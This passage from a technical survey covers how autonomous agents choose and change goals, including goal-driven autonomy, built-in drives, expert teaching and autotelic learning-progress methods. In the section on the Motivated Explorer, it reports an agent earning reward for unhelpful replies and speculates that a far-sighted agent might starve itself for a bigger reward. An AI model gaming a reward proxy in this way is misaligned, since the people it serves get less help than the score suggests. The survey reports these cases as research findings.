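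The driver could have blamed broken brakes instead of ice. Either explanation would justify trying to stop, but driving on afterwards is sensible only if the cause was ice. The agent in the underwater vehicle used a program that searches for plausible explanations, which can involve an event the agent did not see or a mistaken assumption about the initial state. If the program chooses the wrong explanation, even a perfect set of rules may produce the wrong goal.

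Bobrow's driver did not invent its safety goals. They were in the background from the start, and the surprise only changed their priority.

### When a goal becomes unachievable

Sometimes the best response to a surprise is to adjust the goal. *Goal transformation* turns a goal that the agent cannot achieve into a similar one that it can. For example, if a robot building a tower of mortared blocks runs out of mortar, it could finish the tower without mortar, which would be less sturdy but better than no tower.

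In Cox's model, as Aha describes it, each possible change is a function δ that takes one goal and returns another. One such function leaves the goal as it is, another deletes it, and another replaces it with a subgoal. An agent can apply several in a row:

δₙ(… δ₂(δ₁(*g*)) …) = *g*′

Cardona-Rivera, Gardone and colleagues, in *Re-examining the Planning Basis of Goal-driven Autonomy Problems*, write these changes in the same form as a planner's actions. Each change *r* has a set of preconditions, a set of goal conditions to add and a set to delete. If the preconditions hold, the new goal is

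*g*′ = (*g* − DEL(*r*)) ∪ ADD(*r*)

and otherwise the goal stays the same. Suppose the survey robot has to produce a detailed map of the region and return to the launch point, and a strong current drains its battery. A suitable change would have "battery too low for a detailed map" as its precondition. It would delete "detailed map", add "coarse map" and leave the return to the launch point untouched.

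Someone has to decide which goals count as similar. A coarse map may be nearly as good as a detailed one for planning a cable route, but useless to a team looking for mines. The agent also needs a limit on what it can give up, because an agent that could delete any goal could always succeed by deleting all of them. Aha writes that the agent would need to learn when to transform a goal and which change to apply, and that researchers have studied this less than learning to select goals.

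The basic four-step model has no way to represent deadlines or to suspend a goal whose plan has stopped working. Aha's group added both in a more detailed model called the Goal Lifecycle, which tracks each goal from formulation to completion. They tested it in a simulated disaster, where two vehicles had to survey an airport and two office buildings. If a vehicle fell too far behind schedule, the system could adjust the plan, make a new one, postpone the goal or drop it. The system completed more goals with these options than without them.

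### Tests in strategy games and air combat

The main early evidence for goal-driven autonomy comes from *Goal-Driven Autonomy for Responding to Unexpected Events in Strategy Simulations* (2012), in which Klenk, Molineaux and Aha tested ARTUE in two simulators. One was the TAO Sandbox, a navy training program that Auslander, Molineaux and colleagues had adapted for research on agents in *Towards Research on Goal Reasoning with the TAO Sandbox* (2009). The other was Battle of Survival, a strategy game in which players gather resources and fight for territory.

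McKenney and Ruml (2023), in *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA*, summarise the three naval scenarios:

- A ship is identifying nearby vessels when a submarine attacks, which leads ARTUE to add the goals of identifying and destroying the submarine.
- A ship is carrying cargo when lightning strikes an iceberg and a severe storm begins, and ARTUE adds the goals of finding shelter and rescuing people from a sinking vessel.
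- A ship is hunting a submarine that lays mines, and has to sweep the mines as well.

In Battle of Survival, the agent had to collect resources when it knew only some of their locations, protect a unit from enemies it could not see, and explore a map where some routes turned out to be blocked.

Klenk and colleagues compared ARTUE with two planners, one that kept to its initial plan and one that replanned after each discrepancy but never changed its goal. ARTUE outperformed both when the agent had to reason about things it could not observe, and when an opportunity came up outside its current mission.

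The comparison with the second planner is more informative, because that planner could adapt to surprises in every way except by changing its goal. But ARTUE did better partly because its designers had given it rules for storms and sinking ships, so the experiments mainly show that an agent with suitable rules performs better than one without them.

Aha's group later built the *tactical battle manager*, a program that controls uncrewed aircraft flying alongside a human pilot. It is designed for combat between aircraft more than 100 kilometres apart, where positioning and timing matter more than quick reactions. The program scores from 0 to 1 how well the situation satisfies each of several desires, such as staying safe or disrupting the enemy's movements. A goal is a set of preferred scores. Seven kinds of event count as discrepancies, including an incoming missile, low fuel and a better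 target. Rules then determine whether to change the goal, although the pilot can also change it directly.

The researchers ran 200 simulated trials against each opponent, with four aircraft on each side. A trial ended when one team had lost all its aircraft or 20 minutes had passed.

| Opponent | Wins | Losses | No winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent written with the help of former fighter pilots | 165 | 5 | 30 |
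| The same program with every main component simplified | 127 | 50 | 23 |

The program's ability to change goals accounts for only part of these large margins. The full version was also better at recognising enemy behaviour, predicting events and planning. It won significantly more often than versions with any one component simplified, so each component seems to have helped. The program also predicted the outcome of its plans with the same simulator that ran the trials, so its model of its surroundings was more accurate than any real aircraft's would be.

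### The objection that a planner is enough

Paredes and Ruml argue that changing goals needs no separate mechanism, and they aimed this objection at the strategy-game results. They designed their harvester's grid world to reproduce the three scenarios from Battle of Survival, then used a planner with no goal reasoner.

Their planner uses a method called *hindsight optimisation*. The program does not know where all the food and enemies are, so it invents *N* complete worlds that are consistent with what it has seen so far. Planning is much easier within each of these worlds because nothing in them is hidden. For each available action *a*, the program calculates

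*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *C*(*s*, *a*) + (1/*N*) × Σ *plancost*(*s*′, *wᵢ*)

*C* is the cost of the action, *s*′ is the state it leads to, and *plancost* is the cost of the best plan from that state in world *wᵢ*. The program takes the action with the lowest total, observes what happens and repeats the whole calculation, so it can switch targets whenever the averages change.

Paredes and Ruml's tests were small. They ran the resource scenario once, on a strip of ten cells, and in that run the harvester found food closer to home and turned back. They ran the escort scenario in ten different worlds. The harvester took a defender with it before any enemy had appeared, because some of the invented worlds contained an enemy nearby. An agent using goal-driven autonomy is at a disadvantage here if it waits for a surprise, because in the original game it was too late to send a defender once an enemy had attacked.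 In the single exploration test, obstacles cut off one of two pieces of food, and the harvester gave up on it and went for the other.

Paredes and Ruml did not run ARTUE in their grid world, and their planner knew exactly how the enemy would move. McKenney and Ruml addressed the second weakness in a larger experiment, in which a navy ship had to protect four cargo ships from one to three hidden submarines on a grid of 49 cells. The planner assumed that each submarine would pursue one cargo ship until that ship sank, but the submarines switched to whichever ship they could intercept soonest.

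Despite this mistake, the planner had lower average costs over 200 random worlds than ships that stayed still, moved at random, patrolled a fixed route, or patrolled and responded to attacks. Only a planner that could see the submarines did better. The navy ship began to patrol, although nobody had given it a goal or rule for patrolling. McKenney and Ruml did not run ARTUE, so they did not show directly that their planner was as good as ARTUE. The two patrolling strategies were rough stand-ins for the planners that ARTUE had beaten.

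In both experiments, the designers gave the planner a good deal of help. In the naval one, they set the penalty for losing a cargo ship at 80, for losing a navy ship at 40 and for each move at 1, and these numbers determined what the ship should risk to protect the others. They also specified what might be hidden, so the ship prepared for submarines but could not have prepared for an iceberg, which was not in its model. It revised its beliefs after every observation, but only by choosing among the worlds its model allowed.

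McKenney and Ruml fairly point out that ARTUE had just as much help, since its designers wrote its rules and fixed the importance of each goal in advance. McKenney and Ruml's approach also handles conflicts between goals better than a fixed ranking, because a planner can work out what each option would sacrifice in the circumstances. Goal-driven autonomy has an advantage when the model is wrong. It explicitly checks predictions against events, so it may detect a problem even without a good explanation or a rule for what to do. A designer could add a similar check to a planner, so this is not a decisive argument for a separate goal reasoner.

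Cardona-Rivera and colleagues concede that researchers have been unable to define precisely the kind of problem goal-driven autonomy is meant to solve. They propose that the defining feature of such problems is a change in the goal, and that hidden information and random events are not essential. Their example is an adventure game in which the player can see everything relevant and every action has a predictable result. If another character asks the player to fetch an item, the player acquires a goal that was not part of the original problem, and a classical planner has no systematic way to adopt it.

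This definition is clearer, but it does not settle the dispute. A designer could give the player the final goal of completing every quest it receives, and fetching the item would then be a subgoal that a planner could handle. Whether a goal has changed depends partly on how broadly the designer first described it. Cardona-Rivera and colleagues also suggest that agents commonly begin goal reasoning when a condition they are supposed to maintain is violated. The designers would have to supply those conditions too.

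### What followed

Most of these systems date from the 2010s, and some later work is closer to the planners' position. For example, a model in the *Proceedings of the Ninth Goal Reasoning Workshop* selects goals for several underwater vehicles at once by weighing costs against rewards.

Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *R-HTN*, redefine a discrepancy as a state that violates one of the agent's built-in *directives*, such as staying out of hazardous zones. The agent checks its current state and the state that its next action should lead to. When it finds a discrepancy, one version of the agent stops and waits for a new command. The other takes the move that ends closest to its destination without violating a directive.

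In simulations, neither version violated a directive. The conditions were favourable, since the hazardous zones always had gaps between them and never appeared on top of an agent. These agents are more conservative than ARTUE because they refuse or adapt assigned tasks and do not formulate their own goals. Designers still have to write the directives and a separate repair procedure for each kind of task.

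Large language models could take over much of the work of explaining surprises and formulating goals. A current model doesn't need a special rule to suggest that a robot should call for help when it finds a diver trapped in a net. But *Autonomous Question Formation for Large Language Model-Driven AI Systems* (2026) notes that most language-model agents assume that someone has already defined the task, and that they struggle when the relevant goals and risks are not known in advance. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes current AI systems as mostly reactive, driven by prompts, predefined objectives or reward functions. Using a language model would spare designers from writing a rule for each kind of surprise, but they would have to rely on whatever the model had learned about which goals are appropriate.

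Goal-driven autonomy spares designers from writing a complete goal function, but its third step is still a function from situations to goals:

(*d*, *e*, *s*) → *g*′

Designers have to write rules that determine which explanations lead to a new goal and what that goal should be, and they can do this only for explanations they have thought of. If no rule applies, the agent keeps its old goal. The method therefore moves the specification problem from the goal function to the rules that formulate goals. Other researchers have tried to replace hand-written rules with built-in drives or lessons from a human teacher.

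## Getting goals from built-in drives or from a human teacher

An agent that considers a new goal only after a surprise will miss predictable reasons to change its goal. For example, the survey robot's battery may run down exactly as expected. No discrepancy then triggers the four steps of goal-driven autonomy, but the robot eventually has to recharge. To handle such cases, a designer can build in *drives*, which are continuing motives that produce particular goals when they become pressing. Alternatively, a person can teach the agent which goals suit which situations.

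### How a drive produces a goal

In *Motivations for MADbot*, Coddington applies the idea of drives to a Mars rover. Each drive has a name, a value that tracks a measurable quantity, and an importance. For four of the rover's drives, the program generates a goal and passes it to a planner when the value crosses a threshold.

| Drive | What it follows | Threshold | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conserve energy | Battery charge, initially 100 | Below 40 | Recharge |
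| Acquire data | Time since the last panoramic image | Above 100 | Take a panorama |
| Communicate data | Free image storage, initially 30 | Below 10 | Send images to the lander |
| Relocalise | Distance since the last position fix | Above 60 | Fix position again |

A fifth drive, safety, generates the goal of reaching a safe state when an action fails, which may just mean staying put.

In Coddington's example, scientists ask the rover to photograph two objects. It takes the first photograph at waypoint 4. By then 116 units of time have passed without a panorama, so it takes one of those too. It then sets off for waypoint 8 to photograph the second object. On the way it passes waypoint 5, where there is a charger, with exactly 40 units of charge. That is not below the threshold, so it carries on to waypoint 3 and arrives with

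100 − (8 + 10 + 10 + 10 + 1 + 5 + 5 + 1 + 10 + 10) = 30

The energy drive now generates a goal to recharge, which the rover has to weigh against taking the second photograph. Driving to waypoint 8 uses 10 units of energy and taking the photograph uses 5, which would leave 15. Returning the way it came to the charger at waypoint 5 would take 20, so the rover would run out of power on the way. If it recharges first, it reaches the charger with 20 units left, fills up to 100 and still has 75 after taking the photograph. The detour uses 20 extra units and takes some time, but it is clearly the better choice.

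The threshold shows that the rover needs power but not whether the photograph can wait. Coddington intended the importance of each drive to settle such conflicts, but had not yet worked out how the program should choose between competing goals. The planner made this problem worse because it had no model of the battery. It often put a new goal at the end of its plan, which in this example would leave the rover stranded.

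### Putting the drives inside the planner

Coddington's second design makes the drives part of the planner's model of the world. An action is available only if it keeps every value within its threshold. For the battery, the rule is

charge before the action − cost of the action ≥ 40

At waypoint 5 the rover has 40 units, and driving on would leave it with 30, so the planner has to include a recharge first. The rover is already at a charger, and it avoids the detour because the planner takes the battery into account before it crosses the threshold.

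This takes much more computation. Coddington tried three planners with all four drives in the model. One reported that no plan existed, another ran out of time after 30 minutes, and the third found a plan that respected every threshold but contained unnecessary actions. The first two quickly found plans when the model included only one or two drives. The method also depends on the terrain. When Coddington removed the charger at waypoint 5, even the third planner failed.

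The second design has another limitation, which matters more for self-motivation. Its drives restrict how the rover pursues its goals but do not give it any. Once the rover has taken both photographs, it has nothing to do until someone sends another request. With the first design, it would keep taking panoramas and sending them to the lander for as long as it could.

Coddington therefore proposes a hybrid that places each drive inside or outside the planner according to what happens if the rover neglects it. The drives concerning battery charge and position go inside, because a flat battery is fatal and a rover that has lost track of its position cannot act effectively. The other two stay outside because a late panorama does little harm and full storage only means overwriting old images. This division seems sensible for other agents too, since a planner can enforce a few hard limits while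 separate drives keep the agent busy.

Someone still has to know which limits matter. Amos-Binks and Dannenhauer (2019), in *Anticipatory Thinking*, point out that designers fix drives like MADbot's in advance, and propose that the agent instead look for weak points in its own plan. In their example, an agent plans eight moves across terrain where the wind could blow it into a sandpit, and digging itself out would take three actions. It therefore adds two actions to the start of the plan, buying and packing a grappling hook that would get it out in one action. The agent doesn't need a drive written for sandpits, but its model has to include sandpits and wind.

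### Drives that do not depend on the environment

MADbot's drives are specific to a rover with a battery, a camera and a lander. In *Domain-Independent Heuristics for Goal Formulation*, Wilson, Molineaux and Aha (2013) aimed for motives that would work in any environment. They built these motives into M-ARTUE, a version of ARTUE, and used it to guide simulated vehicles inspired by Mars rovers.

According to Vattam and colleagues, M-ARTUE differs from ARTUE only in how it formulates goals. ARTUE applies rules about storms or submarines, while M-ARTUE scores possible goals with a hierarchy of functions that represent its external and internal needs, including exploration. M-ARTUE can therefore consider any goal that scores well, whereas each of MADbot's drives leads to one kind of goal.

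However, Shivashankar, Alford and colleagues note that the scoring does not account for whether achieving one goal could make another impossible later. For example, a rover might drive into a crater for a valuable photograph and be unable to climb out for the next one. MADbot's designers could write a drive against that particular mistake if they thought of it, but an agent with a general motive can foresee the problem only through its model.

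More recent work uses more elaborate drives. Addison (2024), in *la VIDA*, imagines a household robot, Alfred, stranded on an unexplored island with no floors to vacuum. The program derives drives from Alfred's roles, so a housekeeper gets a drive to maintain order. If two drives conflict, the stronger one wins. A goal becomes more urgent the longer Alfred neglects it, and its urgency returns to zero once it is selected. Alfred's motivation system gradually adjusts to experience, which makes this one of the few attempts at the fourth degree of self-motivation.

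In Addison's experiments, Alfred achieved goals of higher average utility with its motivation system than without it. But utility here is a score from 0 to 20 in a largely hand-coded library of goals, so the result depends on how accurate those scores are, and we can't tell from it whether Alfred would choose well on a real island.

### An agent that plans for its own reward

An agent that responds to a threshold doesn't weigh what it gives up by responding. *Towards Self-Motivated, Cognitive, Continually Planning Agents* (Liu and Schubert, 2011) avoids this problem by turning every motive into points. Its agent, the Motivated Explorer (ME), lives in a simulated world with a home, a school, a gym, a plaza and a workplace. Before each action, ME looks three steps ahead, considering up to five options for the first step, four for the second and three for the third, or at most 60 sequences.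 It adds up the points it expects from the actions and resulting states in each sequence, takes the first action of the highest-scoring one, and then plans again.

Eating earns ME more points as it gets hungrier, so at some point eating earns more than the alternatives. There is no set hunger level at which ME must eat.

ME's designers can include a user's satisfaction in the same total. ME earns 10 points for answering a question and 50 for reaching a state where the user knows the answer, and it loses 20 for leaving a question unanswered. Since swimming earns only 12 points and playing the piano 3, ME usually has good reason to answer first, although nothing forces it to. However, ME earns the 10 points for any reply, even an unhelpful one, so they are an imperfect proxy for helping the user. In one exchange, for example, ME replied that it did not know whether the apple juice was tasty.

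Liu and Schubert tested ME without making user questions its main task. It averaged 1,260.85 points over ten runs of 40 actions each. When they made it choose available actions at random, the average fell to −627.65, and one run ended at −1,465.

They also tested a version of ME with badly weighted rewards. They distorted the rewards it expected so that it would pursue only eating pasta it had cooked itself, but scored it with the original rewards. It reliably got its pasta, but averaged only 193 points because it ignored its growing fatigue and passed up other opportunities. Liu and Schubert call such an agent "deluded". The totals exaggerate the loss because the pasta runs were shorter. The one run they print lasted 14 actions and earned about 13 points per action, compared with 32 for the normal agent. The loss was still large, and ME had no way to notice it because it was doing well by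 its own distorted scoring.

Even the original rewards look questionable. ME's reward for cooking is seven times its hunger level, and its reward for eating is four times that level. In one run, ME started with a hunger level of 4 but did not cook and eat until it had reached 21, which earned it 231 points instead of the 44 it would have earned at the start. Getting hungrier carries a penalty, but Liu and Schubert say such penalties are generally small. ME probably did not delay the meal on purpose, since it looks only three steps ahead, but a more far-sighted agent might starve itself to earn a larger reward.

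### Teaching an agent which goals to choose

Setting the right number of points for every activity is hard, and an expert may find it easier to say what to do in a particular case. Powell and colleagues used this approach for T-ARTUE, the trainable version of ARTUE that learned in the naval simulator. It detects and explains discrepancies as ARTUE does but has no hand-written rules for turning an explanation into a goal.

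Instead, T-ARTUE compares its situation with stored *cases*. A case records the state, the discrepancy and the explanation as a set of literals, along with the goal that was right and how important it was. Each literal has a weight. The basic measure of similarity is

similarity = weight of the case's literals that also hold now / weight of all the case's literals

All the weights start at 1, so at first irrelevant details count as much as essential ones. Suppose a storm is approaching and T-ARTUE has two cases, each with 40 literals. The case that recommends seeking shelter shares 25 literals with the present situation, including "there are signs of a storm", and scores 0.63. The other case, from a calm day, recommends sailing on to port. It shares 30 literals, mostly ships' positions, and scores 0.75, so the agent sails on despite the storm.

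Now suppose T-ARTUE learns that only the signs of a storm matter in the first case, and reduces the weight of its other 39 literals to 0.01. The score of that case rises to

(1 + 24 × 0.01) / (1 + 39 × 0.01) ≈ 0.89

and the agent seeks shelter. T-ARTUE also adjusts the score for the importance of the goal, while preventing an important goal from winning on a very poor match.

The expert helps it learn in three ways:

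- **Choosing a goal.** The worse the best match is, the more likely T-ARTUE is to ask for help. It shows the expert the current state and the types of goal its planner can handle. The expert names a goal and its importance, and T-ARTUE stores the answer as a new case.
- **Confirming a rule.** T-ARTUE looks for combinations of literals that appear in at least three cases with the same goal. It proposes them as rules, and if the expert confirms one, it adjusts the weights in the matching cases. If the expert rejects them all, the expert has to supply a goal.
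- **Criticising decisions.** After a trial, the expert can recommend a different goal or point out which literals should have mattered. For example, T-ARTUE may rescue a sinking vessel and not realise that it should now head for port, because its cases give too little weight to the fact that the rescue is over.

Powell and colleagues trained it for 30 trials in each of two scenarios and repeated the training ten times. They treated the original ARTUE's performance as optimal.

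| Scenario | Trials before it held 90% of optimal performance | Average queries over 30 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines, mines and a ship in distress | 5 | 26.9 |
| Storm, iceberg and a sinking vessel | 15 | 11.2 |

T-ARTUE did well sooner in the submarine scenario but continued to ask questions throughout training. In the iceberg scenario, 90% of its queries came in the first ten trials. Powell and colleagues left explaining this difference to future research.

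They also varied how often the expert criticised mistakes. When the expert noticed only some mistakes, T-ARTUE took longer to learn but eventually performed almost as well. The catastrophic failures occurred when it received no criticism. An agent that asks for help when it finds no good match depends on criticism, because a bad lesson can produce a close match, which gives the agent little reason to ask.

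These tests used scripted programs, or *oracles*, in place of a human expert. The oracles answered every query and noticed mistakes with a set probability. A real officer might answer the same question differently on different days, or approve a rule that merely looks plausible. The results therefore show how much teaching T-ARTUE needs from a very reliable teacher, and it would probably need more from a person.

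Experts can also teach by example. Vattam and colleagues describe EISBot, which plays the strategy game StarCraft. It finds a moment in a recorded expert game that resembles its current position and adopts a later state from the same recording as its goal. The expert doesn't have to answer questions, but the agent has to infer which parts of the expert's position were worth copying.

### What people still have to supply

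These agents need fewer hand-written goal rules than ARTUE, but all of them depend on choices that people make.

| Agent | What people supply | What the agent works out |
|---|---|---|
| MADbot | The drives, their thresholds and the kind of goal each produces | When to pursue each goal |
| M-ARTUE | General motives and a model of the environment | Which possible goal best serves the motives |
| ME | Points for actions and states, and a model of its actions | Which sequence of actions earns the most |
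| T-ARTUE | The types of goal, and an expert to answer and criticise | Which goal suits each situation |

A mistake in a drive affects the agent wherever it goes. If the Mars rover's battery threshold were 95 and recharging always came first, the rover would use 8 units on its first leg, turn back to the charger at its starting point, and repeat this forever. Designers would notice this quickly and could fix it by changing one number. A drive that is only slightly too strong is harder to spot, because the agent still does useful work.

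A wrong lesson affects only situations that resemble the original one, so it can go unnoticed until one comes up. To find it, someone has to review the agent's decisions, which is hard when a vehicle is out of contact for weeks. Teaching is therefore safer when the expert can criticise many practice runs before launch. Drives are better suited to needs that designers can foresee and measure, such as power. An agent could use both, but Vattam and colleagues note that T-ARTUE does not weigh internal needs against external goals. It would learn to recharge only if the expert taught it to.

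MADbot and T-ARTUE are both limited to the kinds of goals that people have given them. MADbot's drives always lead to the same few goals, and T-ARTUE's expert has to choose a goal that the planner already accepts. To discover new kinds of goals, an agent must first learn what it could achieve.

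## Learning a space of goals and choosing which to practise

*Autotelic agents* set their own goals and practise them, which lets them find out what they can achieve. The name joins the Greek words for self (*auto*) and end (*telos*). Researchers usually train these agents by reinforcement learning without an outside task, hoping they will build a wide range of skills that people can use later.

Suppose the survey robot spends a month in a sheltered lagoon before its first mission. It could practise reaching particular points, following a rock wall or docking in a current, but nobody tells it which to work on. It therefore has to describe possible goals, recognise when it has reached one and decide which to try next.

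### Goals that an agent can practise

In a survey of the field, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, define a goal as a pair

*g* = (*z*, *R*)

where *z* is a compact description of the goal and *R* is a function that measures whether, or how nearly, the agent has achieved it. In the simplest case *R* is a *success test* that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. For the survey robot, *z* might be the coordinates of a point in the lagoon, and *R* might return 1 if the robot comes within five metres of it. The *goal space* is the set of goals that the agent can represent. Here it contains every point in the lagoon, although the designers wrote only one template and one test.

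A goal can also be a trade-off. Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer (2017), in *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*, give the example of a wheeled robot that can push a ball around a room. It scores each attempt with

*R* = α exp(−‖*d* − *d*₁‖²) + β*d*₂ + (1 − α − β) exp(−*d*₃²)

where *d* is the movement it wants to give the ball, *d*₁ is the ball's actual movement, *d*₂ is the robot's smallest distance from the walls and *d*₃ is the energy it used. The robot sets its own goal by choosing *d*, α and β. With α = 0 and β = 1, for example, the goal is simply to stay away from the walls.

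An ordinary reinforcement learner has a policy that takes the current state and returns an action, so it needs new training whenever its goal changes. An autotelic agent typically has a *goal-conditioned policy*, which takes the goal as a second input:

π(*s*, *z*) → *a*

One policy then serves the whole goal space, and what the robot learns about reaching one point can help it reach others nearby.

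### The practice loop

Most autotelic agents repeat the same few steps thousands of times:

1. Observe the situation and sample a goal from the goal space.
2. Attempt the goal for a limited time, with some random variation in the actions.
3. Score the attempt with the success test.
4. Relabel the attempt with goals that it happened to reach.
5. Update the policy and the record of how well each goal is going.
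6. Choose the next goal in the light of that record.

The fourth step makes practice far more productive. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. The player can still learn that the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right. Similarly, if the survey robot aims for a point to the north and a current carries it to the north-east, it can store the attempt twice, as a failure to reach the northern point and as a success at reaching the point where it ended up. Both records are accurate because the effect of an action doesn't depend on the robot's goal.

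Andrychowicz and colleagues tested relabelling on a puzzle in which an agent must turn one row of bits into another by flipping one bit at a time. The agent loses a point for every step until the two rows match. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, so an agent that starts by acting at random will almost never succeed. A standard algorithm could solve the puzzle only up to 13 bits, but adding relabelling raised that limit to 50.

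The method requires that the agent can apply the success test to any goal, including goals it wasn't pursuing, and can identify a goal that a given state satisfies. Both are easy if goals are coordinates, but much harder for a goal such as leaving the reef undisturbed, because somebody first has to define what counts as a disturbance.

### How easy goals lead to harder ones

Letting an agent practise whatever it likes can help even if its designers care about only one skill, because some skills are almost impossible to discover directly. In an expanded version of the work on goal exploration, Forestier, Portelas and colleagues (2017) placed agents in a scene from the video game Minecraft, where they could use a pickaxe to break some blocks and reach a cart behind them. Agents with random policies found the pickaxe in 0.04% of attempts and never moved the cart in 800,000 attempts.

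Other agents chose an object to practise with and then a random target for it. An agent practising moving around had about a 10% chance of coming across the pickaxe. Practising with the pickaxe gave it about a 1% chance of breaking a block, and practising with the blocks gave it about an 8% chance of discovering the cart. Agents that pursued only cart goals failed at every one the researchers tested.

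Designers who know the right order can achieve the same thing by setting the goals themselves. Agents that followed a hand-written sequence produced a median of 787 different outcomes with the cart, compared with 360 for agents that chose objects by their own progress and 162 for those that chose at random. Self-chosen goals are therefore most useful when designers don't know which skills help an agent learn others.

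### Measuring learning progress

An agent that chooses goals at random spends much of its time on things it can already do or will never be able to do. Many autotelic agents instead use *learning progress*, the recent change in their success rate at a goal, to decide what to practise.

The algorithm CURIOUS, which Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*, introduced, is an early example. The agent sets aside about a tenth of its attempts as tests of itself. Its competence *C* at a type of goal is the average result of the last *l* tests, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Learning progress is the difference between two successive averages:

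*LP* = *C*(*n*) − *C*(*n* − *l*)

where *n* is the number of tests so far. If there are *N* types of goal, the agent practises type *i* with probability

*pᵢ* = ε/*N* + (1 − ε) × |*LPᵢ*| / Σ|*LPⱼ*|

Here ε is the share of choices that the agent makes at random. Forestier and colleagues set it to 20%, and the example below uses the same value.

| Survey robot's goal | Earlier success rate | Latest success rate | Change | Share of practice |
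|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold position in calm water | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 10% |
| Follow a rock wall | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 83% |
| Dock in a strong current | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 7% |

For the rock wall, the calculation is 0.2/3 + 0.8 × 0.20/0.21 ≈ 0.83. The robot makes no progress at docking but still tries it occasionally because of the random choices. Without them, it would never notice if its other skills had made docking learnable.

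The formula uses the absolute value of the change so that the agent returns to skills it is losing. A neural network can forget one skill while it trains on others. If the robot's success rate at holding position fell from 0.95 to 0.75, the change would be as large as the improvement at following the wall, and each goal would get about 47% of the practice. If the formula counted only improvements, holding position would get 7% and might keep getting worse.

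### Why surprise is a poor guide

Some earlier methods encouraged curiosity differently, by rewarding the agent for errors in its predictions. This leads the agent to seek out things it doesn't yet understand, but it also rewards watching things that nobody could predict. The survey robot might hover in front of a stream of bubbles forever, because each new bubble would bring another prediction error and so another reward. If the robot were rewarded for improving its predictions instead, it would have no reason to stay once they stopped improving.

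A preference for goals of medium difficulty has a similar weakness. Colas and colleagues point out in their survey that a goal may look moderately difficult only because the environment sometimes makes it impossible. If a gate opens at random half the time, the robot will get through it in about half its attempts, however long it practises.

Forestier and colleagues tested resistance to such distractions with a simulated arm that could pick up sticks and use them to move toys. The scene also contained a cat and a dog that wandered at random, and eight objects that the arm couldn't move. Agents guided by learning progress moved one of the sticks to 62% of the possible positions, compared with 37% for agents that chose objects at random. When the researchers removed the distractions, the two methods did about equally well.

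Their experiments on real robots gave similar results, but only in a larger trial. The first trial, with three runs of each method, showed little difference. In the larger one, the 23 runs guided by learning progress explored the joysticks, ball, light and sound significantly more than the 16 guided by random choice. Learning progress seems to help mainly by steering agents away from hopeless goals, which is a substantial benefit in any environment with many of them.

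However, noise can mislead an agent that estimates its progress from few attempts. If it compares ten attempts with the previous ten, its success rate on a goal decided by a coin toss will appear to change by about 18 percentage points on average. That is almost as much as the robot's real improvement at following the wall. With 100 attempts in each group, the average falls to about six points. Taking the absolute value of the change makes the problem worse because apparent gains and losses don't cancel out. Longer records reduce the noise, but they make the agent slower to notice that it has mastered a skill or begun to learn a new one.

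### CURIOUS and its hand-made groups

CURIOUS controlled a simulated robot arm in front of two cubes. It had four achievable types of goal: reaching a point, pushing a cube, picking one up and placing it at a target, and stacking one cube on the other. Colas and colleagues could also add impossible types, which involved pushing cubes that moved at random out of the arm's reach.

The agent learned to reach, then push, then pick and place, and finally stack. At one point it began to lose its ability to pick and place, so its measured progress on that goal rose and it returned to practising it.

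The researchers tested recovery by shifting the arm's reading of one cube's position partway through training, which ruined its ability to push that cube. CURIOUS took 43,000 attempts to regain 95% of its earlier overall performance, while the same system choosing at random took 78,000. The advantage of CURIOUS also grew as the researchers added impossible types of goal. With seven of them, an agent that chose at random would spend only 36% of its practice on things it could learn.

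These results depended on how the designers divided the goals. When Colas and colleagues instead required an agent to satisfy all goal types at once, it learned nothing, because the arm couldn't reach for one point while placing a cube at another. CURIOUS also measured progress as an average over each type, which works only if the goals within a type are about equally learnable.

### Predicting progress across thousands of goals

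A designer can group goals by hand when there are only a few types, but goals written in ordinary language are too numerous and varied for this. An agent that tested itself separately on each of 25,000 goals would need 25,000 attempts just to try each one once.

Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, trained a language model to predict its own success instead. The model reads a goal *g* and estimates the probability *C*(*g*) that the agent will achieve it. The system stores earlier versions of this estimator and calculates progress as

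|*C*(*g*) now − *C*(*g*) as an earlier version estimates it|

Each attempt updates the estimator, which changes its predictions for similar goals too. If the agent learns to grow one plant, for example, its predicted success at growing other plants should rise before it has tried them.

The researchers tested MAGELLAN in Little-Zoo, a simple text world in which an agent picks up objects and combines them to grow plants and animals. Each goal consists of an instruction and a set of objects. Without water, for instance, the agent cannot grow the plants it needs to produce a lion. Of the 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible and only 25 (0.1%) involved growing a carnivore. An agent that chose goals uniformly at random would try those 25 about 500 times in total over 500,000 attempts.

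Among methods without expert-made groups, only MAGELLAN reached a success rate of at least 90% in every category. Its average error in predicting its success at goals it had never practised was 0.11, compared with 0.53 for a method that recorded each goal separately and assumed a success rate of zero for any new goal.

A method given the correct groups from expert knowledge, including one for all the impossible goals, still learned faster than MAGELLAN because its random choices could easily avoid that group. The agent was small, with 248 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and its world was fully visible and predictable. Gaven and colleagues advise against applying their findings to open-ended learning in the real world.

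### Work in 2026

Past improvement is only a rough guide to future improvement. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026), which deals with agents that adapt during a task, suggests that future research could measure progress by how well the agents perform after adapting.

Another approach is to have a language model predict what a training decision will lead to. In *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026), the learner is a single goal-conditioned policy for the survival game Craftax. It earns 1 point for reaching the selected goal and nothing for partial progress or other achievements. A language model may encode the fact that a player needs wood before building a table, which an agent relying on learning progress would have to learn. But the policy doesn't have that information, so a sensible order for a person may not be the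 best one for the policy.

*SUN* (2026) considers when an agent should give up on a goal it has chosen. If it keeps every goal until it succeeds, it may waste time on one that has become unreachable. If it reconsiders at every step, its estimates may change so quickly that it behaves almost at random. Under the proposed rule, the agent records the estimated value of pursuing a goal when it chooses that goal, and chooses again if the current estimate falls below the recorded one. This resembles goal-driven autonomy, except that the discrepancy that triggers a new choice is between two of the agent's own estimates.

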